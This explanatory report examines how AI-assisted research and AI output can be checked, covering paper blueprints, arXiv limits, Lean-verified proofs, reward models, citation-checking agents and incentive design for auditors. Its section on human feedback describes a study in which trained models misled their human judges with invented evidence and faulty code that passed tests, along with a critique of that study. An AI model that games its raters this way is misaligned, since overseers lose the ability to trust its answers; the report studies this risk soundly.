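Ma argues that better models alone will not solve the problem. As long as plausible papers earn rewards, careless authors and paper mills, which sell fake papers, can keep using unreliable models. Better models also let one author produce many more papers, and someone still has to check each one.

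Ma therefore wants authors to submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a file that maps the argument. It has a separate entry for each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and links that record which entries support or contradict each other. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to organise machine-checked proofs. Software can flag a claim that has no support, and different reviewers can examine different parts.

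Ma's paper has its own blueprint, so reviewers can attach an objection to a premise without first reconstructing the whole argument. They can do this, for example, if they doubt the paper's premise that the effort of checking has fallen less than the effort of writing.

A blueprint saves time overall only if enough people check the paper. If it takes the author five hours to make and saves each checker one hour, three referees would save only three hours, and it would take five checkers to break even. Ma expects AI agents to do much of the structuring, which would reduce the author's work. But a paper mill could then produce blueprints as easily as papers. Ma accepts that people will fake them and hopes only that some inconsistencies will be easier to spot. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints help reviewers work faster or find more errors.

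### Can AI reviewers keep up?

One reply to Ma is that AI can make reviewing cheap too. AI has to write each paper separately, just as it has to review each one, so a large number of papers need not give authors an advantage. At $15 of computing per paper, reviewing IJCAI's 6,342 submissions would cost about $95,000.

Accuracy is a more serious obstacle. Ma cites tests in which AI systems found too few of the significant errors in manuscripts to be useful as a filter. At IJCAI, the AI researcher Michael Thielscher said that reviews by language models had compared poorly with human ones. But such evidence dates quickly, and models have improved a great deal since one of Ma's benchmarks on reproducibility appeared in 2025.

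Even if AI reviewers were much better, a paper mill with access to one before submission could revise a fake paper until the reviewer approved it, without making the findings any truer. This works less well against narrow checks, because a paper passes a reference lookup only if it cites real papers, and passes a rerun only if its code produces the reported numbers.

AI reviewers therefore look most useful for the first three levels in the table, where they can compare a paper with its sources or run its code. That would free referees to think about the argument. Ma argues that long prose arguments are hard for models to follow too, so blueprints could help AI reviewers. But neither AI reviewers nor blueprints can establish that somebody really did an experiment.

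### New limits at arXiv

arXiv does not conduct peer review, but volunteer moderators screen what people submit. It has introduced four restrictions since October 2025:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must already have passed peer review |
| January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established author in their field |
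| May 2026 | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output leads to a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two new papers a month, including rejected ones |

The first rule moves checking from arXiv's moderators to journal and conference referees. arXiv explained that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as quoted by 404 Media.

The endorsement rule puts the burden on newcomers. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough, and that arXiv changed the rule to curb fraudulent submissions. A doctoral student with a well-known supervisor can get an endorsement by asking someone in their department, but someone at a small college may not know any established arXiv author.

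The threat of a one-year ban gives each co-author a reason to check the paper, because arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv's examples of clear evidence include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to fill in the real numbers. After the ban ends, some authors must get their work through peer review before posting it, typically for three papers. Integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. The ban also does little to stop someone who checks every reference but invents the data.

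The monthly limit will probably have a modest effect. In September 2026, only 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month, so the limit could have blocked no more than that share. It also applies to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns submitting. By 23 October 2026, arXiv had received 31,672 papers that month, more than in all of October 2025. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) finds that output has become more concentrated, but the most prolific 1% of authors still account for only 6.5% of appearances on papers, up from 5.4%.

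Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to how much time its volunteers have, even though AI lets some researchers get from question to result in days. Her strongest example is someone who has three sound papers in a month and now has to wait, even if the papers would be easy to check.

Rules about AI use may also be hardest on people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among scholars with Asian names, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-written sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points for first authors outside English-speaking countries and 4.6 points for those within them. Banning people for invented references is fairer to second-language writers than banning them for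 prose that sounds like AI, because anyone can avoid the ban by checking their references.

### Making authors review or pay

Some conferences recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers. Anyone who submits to PRICAI, an AI conference for the Pacific region, joins the pool of potential reviewers, according to its *Important Dates*. ICML calls its version reciprocal reviewing. This practice lets reviewing capacity grow with submissions. If each paper needs three reviews and each recruit writes six (roughly the number in IJCAI's *Call for PC Members*), one author from every two papers is enough. But the recruits may have little experience and little motivation to find errors.

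In 2026, IJCAI charged $100 for each submission under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), unless none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. An author's second paper therefore added $200, because the first one lost its exemption. A professor with eight submissions owed $800, or her co-authors did. A student's only paper also cost $100 if his supervisor was on another submission. The fee is minor for a well-funded laboratory, but it could stop a researcher who has no grant from submitting.

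The programme chair, Diego Calvanese, partly credited this policy with limiting the number of submissions. If the counts for 2025 and 2026 are comparable, submissions still rose by 17%, about half the growth in computer science papers on arXiv. The fee may have slowed the increase, but so may other differences between the two years.

All the proceeds go to reviewers as discounts on conference registration. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* offers free registration to reviewers who complete every stage on time and take on extra papers, and discounts of 50% or 25% to others. The benefit is not transferable, so a reviewer who can't afford to travel to the conference gets nothing. Even if every submission were charged $100, that would come to about $33 for each of three reviews, or roughly $8 an hour for a four-hour review.

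The reward for reviewing depends mostly on finishing the work. IJCAI counts a review as acceptable unless someone raised serious concerns about it during the reviewing period, so a referee who misses an invented reference can still get free registration. A referee who spends an extra day finding a fatal error earns no more than one who did not look for it.

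## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

A referee with a few hours to review a mathematics paper has to accept many of its steps without checking them. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often within minutes. AI has made such proofs much faster to write, so mathematics is now the clearest case where checking a result takes far less effort than finding it.

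### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which is either an axiom (an agreed starting assumption) or follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the step "12 is even" if earlier steps state that "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4". A program can check this without using the meaning of "even", because it only compares the form of the sentences with the rule. A proof of 1,000 such steps needs 1,000 small checks, however hard the proof was to find.

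The search for a proof has no such limit. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are 10^1000 sequences of 1,000 steps. Someone working on an open question also doesn't know how long a proof would be or whether one exists. Mathematicians and AI models use judgment to choose which steps to try, but that doesn't guarantee they will ever finish.

### Lean and its kernel

Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

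Within Lean, users have to trust only the kernel, a small program that checks finished proofs. The kernel should reject any proof with a faulty step, so it doesn't matter how a person or an AI model came up with the proof. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), a bug in a proof checker's kernel let a false proof through in July 2026, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. To guard against such bugs, users can recheck a proof with separately written programs. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) counts 36 of them. But different checkers can still make correlated errors. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

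Breitner has since built a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that this is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and that the software used to build con-leche could still have faults. Still, a false proof would now have to get past several quite different programs.

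### Twenty years of work on stacked oranges

In 1998 Hales announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not verify all the calculations.

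Hales then organised a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014 with two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. It is about 500,000 lines long and took some 20 work-years to write. Anyone can now have a computer check it again, but hardly any other theorem would have justified so much work. For decades, the main work in formal checking was translating the proof into a form that a computer could read.

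### What translation costs now

AI can now do most of the translation. The figures below for Kepler and the topology textbook come from Hales. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the third project, in which its model Claude worked largely without help.

| What was translated | Completed | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 20 work-years | 500,000 |
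| Large parts of a topology textbook | January 2026 | 2 weeks | 130,000 |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | 13 million |

Hales's team averaged about 25,000 lines per work-year, while Claude averaged more than a million lines a day. These figures overstate the difference, because AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary. For example, the company Math Inc. translated a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and pruning cut the translation from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The eleven days are also elapsed time, which doesn't measure what the computing cost.

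Some steps that people find obvious are laborious to translate into a form that a computer can check. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a well-known proof about algorithms that use random numbers. Claude translated the difficult argument about probability without much trouble. Showing that a computer could carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time was more complicated. Fortnow had thought this step too obvious to mention in an earlier write-up. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a formal proof of one of the theorems that had prompted it, and he suggested that readers might ignore the post.

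Ordinary researchers can now translate their own work into Lean too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

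In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the answers. The refutations show that, for every positive constant c, a computer can solve 3-SAT in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn), where n is the number of answers. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words).

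OpenAI published a Lean proof with its announcement. Within days, the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs for people to read. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

On 23 November the two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about a quantity called the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both come with Lean versions, which Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* certify them well beyond what a journal would normally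 require.

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had released an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which states that the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker con-leche verified it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another checker took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads.

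Even if a model had written the whole proof in an hour, con-leche's check would have taken about a twentieth of that time. This comparison leaves out the time to compile the code and the work of the volunteers who ran the checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, by which time dozens of people had compiled it.

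### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily someone could misstate it:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

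In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean would therefore accept a one-line proof of its negation. The proof would be correct, but it would not disprove Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem is about positive numbers.

An expert would notice this mistake at once, but other mismatches take more effort to find. Buzzard found that for around 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A gap between the code and the paper can also be harmless. OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

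Sometimes the statement is long because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, in a form that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Reading them at a minute a line would take about 93 hours, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter. He thinks Axiom's success in proving the statement is the best evidence that it is right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and then no proof would have passed. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by seven specialists including Avigad and Buzzard, warns that rushing to translate everything is likely to do lasting damage.

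The Riemann Hypothesis was easier in this respect because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib. It also attracted far more volunteers. Five weeks after OpenAI released its 722 papers, nobody had systematically tested whether the Lean code proved what many of the papers claimed, although anyone was free to do so. The tests were much the same in both cases, and most of OpenAI's files were presumably far smaller than Alpöge's. People probably had less reason to run the tests on OpenAI's papers, because confirming an obscure result brings less excitement and reputation than confirming the Riemann Hypothesis.

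### Hidden assumptions

A proof can also pass because its author assumed too much. The author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one step. Lean also has a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap to fill later. Both are easy to detect, because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one the placeholder adds. Sutherland ran this command on the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic reports the same for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

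For greater safety, a reviewer can write the intended statement in a short file of her own and leave the proof blank. A tool called Comparator, which de Moura describes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, then checks whether the submitted code proves that statement. The reviewer has to read only her own file and the definitions it uses, even if the proof is millions of lines long.

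### What the result means

A successful check doesn't show why a theorem matters. VP ≠ VNP resembles the conjecture P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the new result doesn't provide a technique strong enough to settle P versus NP. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

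Interpreting the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis takes similar care. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. Those arguments no longer work, but the problems may still be hard. For instance, the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript as a student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. A reader who knows only that Lean accepted a proof understands even less. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and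 Prompts that believing a result because of Lean is basically an appeal to authority. The simpler proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali are therefore useful even though the result was no longer in doubt.

### Why a diagnosis is different

Lean can check a proof because everything that determines whether the proof is correct is in the file or in a library the file imports. The terms have exact definitions, fixed rules determine whether each step is valid, and no later discovery can make a valid proof invalid. Software tests give weaker assurance because they confirm how a program behaves only in the cases someone thought to test.

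Suppose a doctor wrote her reasoning in a formal language: anyone with this infection and no penicillin allergy should receive penicillin, and this patient has the infection and no allergy, so he should receive penicillin. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows. But if the patient has an allergy that nobody recorded, the penicillin could kill him, and checking the logic would not reveal the mistake. Diagnoses are also usually probabilistic, so a new blood test can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before.

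In a legal argument, the two sides also disagree about the premises and what the words mean. A lawyer could define "reasonable care" precisely enough for a computer, but her opponent would dispute the definition, and a judge would have to decide. A program can check whether she filed an appeal within 30 days, but it can't settle whether she had a good excuse for filing late.

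## Training and checking AI when people cannot judge the answer

Lean can check a proof in minutes, so an AI company can have a model attempt thousands of proofs and reward it for the ones that pass. Most tasks people give a model have no such test. Someone has to judge whether a summary is fair or a plan is sensible, and training requires a very large number of these judgements.

### How a rating becomes a reward

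The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The original model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose training needs scores for a million answers, and a person takes five minutes to judge each one. That would take about 83,000 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $2.5 million. If people rate only 50,000 answers and a reward model scores the rest, the human ratings cost $125,000. Spending an hour on each of the 50,000 would raise that to $1.5 million, so developers have a strong reason to keep judgements quick.

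The training therefore rewards answers that the reward model predicts a hurried person would approve, and these are not always right. If raters approve confident wrong answers more often than hesitant wrong ones, the model will learn to sound confident even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

### Is judging easier than doing?

This method works only if people can judge work that they could not easily have done themselves. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a research programme that assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". If he is right, people could have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe, then check the results.

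John Wentworth, another researcher in AI alignment, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he thoroughly researched any item in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought the item, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects AI systems to produce safety research with similar hidden flaws, because the people who commission it won't know what to look for either.

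The best reply is that checking can be hard and still be easier than doing the work. A buyer may miss several flaws in a refrigerator, but she would do far worse if she tried to build one. Delegating to an AI system can be worthwhile whenever checking its output takes a person less effort than doing the work, even if checking takes a thousand times as much effort as the system spent. A high ratio of checking effort to the system's effort therefore does not refute Christiano.

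The halting problem is a counterexample to the general claim. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. In practice, though, a reviewer doesn't have to accept every program. If she can't tell whether a program will stop, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

A reviewer will send an output back only if she knows she is unsure about it. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that the risky outputs are the ones a reviewer feels sure about but has misjudged, though the commenter expects these to be rare with a good reviewer. Seeing the outcome may not help the reviewer much, either. Another comment describes a product that fails if any of 100 workers makes a mistake. When it fails, a worker still can't tell whether his own part was to blame.

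The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often reviewers are confident but wrong. Training could make this more common because it rewards errors that raters don't notice.

### A disputed experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it solved a programming problem by writing code. For each task, people judged answers to 250 sampled questions from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew how to program judged the code, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each answer.

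For the story questions, the researchers tried both a general reward model, which they had trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and a reward model made for the task. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
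|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, but the models got hardly any more answers right. They invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

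Laziness or a lack of reward can't explain why the evaluators' results got worse. On the story questions, they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time on the programs.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the model received fewer than 500 during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, this was too little to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

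The critics re-ran the story task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, but the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

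The critics did not re-run the other two versions or repeat the tests with people. Wen told them that the human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, but they reply that those judges had other aids.

The experiment is still some evidence that a model can learn to sound right when it can't find the correct answer and its judge can't recognise it. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary training creates those conditions. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and the wrong answers from those models misled people far less. The critics accept the general risk and say that products trained on users' feedback have already misled people.

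### Tasks with tests and tasks without

Developers can avoid relying on unreliable raters where an automatic test exists. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to verify. It gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms. If the goal is to solve one important open problem, a system only has to solve that problem, so developers don't have the usual worry that a model will do well on its training problems and fail on new ones.

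Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

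The experts in these studies could tell that the agents' papers and test designs were poor, so people can judge at least some open-ended work. But it is hard to do this often enough for training. If reviewing a paper takes six hours, scoring 10,000 papers would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 work-years. A model could do the scoring instead, but the result on philosophical arguments suggests its scores would be less reliable than people's.

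Nobody yet knows how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that people cannot easily check. For example, a model that learns to plan a long programming job may also get better at planning a study. Newsroom America describes how far such skills carry over as the central question behind METR's new tests.

### How well AI agents check citations

Checking citations is a good test of AI checkers because a person can establish the right answer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), the full paper on Princeton's test, uses 1,300 short passages. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in half of these passages. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case had decided, which the researchers checked by hand. Across all the passages, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations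 contained an error.

They set aside 390 passages to test AI agents that could search the web and a free legal database. The table shows the share of errors that two of the agents caught:

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
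| Misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Princeton CITP's summary gives slightly different figures for the GPT-5 agent, including 82.8% for all errors, so it probably describes a different version of the test. Page numbers were difficult partly because free databases often leave them out.

The agents also raised false alarms. Only 40.8% of the GPT-5 agent's flags were right, compared with 76.1% of Claude Code's. For every 100 real errors, the GPT-5 agent caught 84 and raised about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code caught 63 and raised about 20. Some false alarms involved genuine cases that were missing from the free database. The GPT-5 agent flagged a quarter of these cases as errors, and an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds.

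Even with the false alarms, either agent could save a lot of time. The dataset has about 406 citations for every 100 errors. If each citation or flag takes a person five minutes to check, the choices are roughly these:

| What the person checks | Hours | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Every citation | 34 | 0 |
| The GPT-5 agent's flags | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Code's flags | 7 | 37 |

This assumes that the person never makes a mistake, which makes the first row look better than it should. The GPT-5 agent found more than ten typing errors lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216" for "276" in a reference. But real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these passages, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

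This version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may be better checkers. But their output can also need more checking. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to look up.

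False alarms are a problem in code review too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct programs failed to meet their requirements. An agent that acts on such a judgment may break working code. For this reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts both the errors an AI reviewer fixes and those it introduces.

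### When two checkers miss the same errors

A firm could try to catch the remaining errors by adding a second AI checker. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 100. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those and 10 remain, or 1% of the original errors. If both miss the same errors, all 100 remain. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 50 remain, which is five times the 10 that the firm would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

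Catalini, Hui and Wu assumed that AI systems share blind spots, and there is now some evidence that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of data, covering 349 models and questions with up to ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

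Choosing models from different companies only partly avoids shared errors. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, whichever company had made them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

The firm needs to know how often a second model misses an error that the first has missed, but these rates only measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

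*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to showing what a firm gains from using several models. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and often outvoted the ones that were right.

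A second review by the same model can produce new findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of all the findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both. If each review produced 100 findings, about 69 would appear in both and the second review would add about 31 new ones, some of which could be false alarms. A firm can test whether a second checker is worth having by planting errors in its own documents and counting how many both checkers miss.

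### Agents that review their own code

Many software firms already use AI to check AI output. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. The figure doesn't show whether the reviewing agent starts afresh or uses a different model, either of which might reduce the errors that writer and reviewer share. The survey was run by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and gains if firms worry about letting coding agents check themselves.

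Most respondents (82%) said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, though 58% understand the purpose of a change without following every detail. A person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, according to 74%. This removes false alarms but can't catch errors the AI reviewer missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so most of these organisations would struggle to tell whether AI review was letting more errors through.

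### When an AI check saves human work

An AI check saves a human reviewer time when it gives her something she can confirm quickly. She might need weeks to find out whether a large program has a security flaw, but only minutes to run a script that demonstrates one. If an agent claims that a quotation is wrong and links to the relevant page, she can compare the two immediately.

If the AI checker finds nothing wrong, the human reviewer has nothing to confirm. She can rely on that result only if someone has measured how many errors the checker misses in similar work. Otherwise, she can save time only by reviewing the work less carefully and hoping the checker was right.

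Fahn and Li, in a commentary on AI in organisations, argue that people look less carefully once an algorithm has made the first check. Automation bias may be one reason, but looking less carefully can also be rational, because careful reading is worth less when fewer errors remain.

Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors, and a reviewer working alone finds 80 of them and misses 20. Now suppose an AI checker removes 70 of the errors before she starts. If she reads as carefully as before, she finds 24 of the remaining 30 and misses only 6. But if she skims and finds only 6, she misses 24, more than when she worked alone. To miss no more than 20, she has to find at least 10 of the 30. That may be hard, because the AI checker has probably already removed the errors that were easiest to spot.

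## Rules and payments that give checkers a reason to find errors

A reviewer who skims because an AI has already checked the work is responding sensibly to her incentives, so telling her to be careful may not help much. Her employer or a regulator could instead change who appoints her, who pays her and what she earns by finding an error. The best evidence that such changes work is a field experiment with pollution auditors in India, done long before ChatGPT.

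### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to make those reports honest.

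Under the old system, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But an auditor who reported high readings still risked losing the client, while a reputation for leniency attracted new ones. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably wrote down readings they had never taken.

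The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, switched to a new system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per plant | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | No regular ones | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
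| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned the highest fee, and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, old-system auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

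Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

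### Why no single change gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses each contributed to the more honest reports or the fall in pollution. They think the changes depended on each other. Auditors could have taken a higher fee without reporting more honestly if nobody repeated their measurements, and repeat measurements would have had less effect if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

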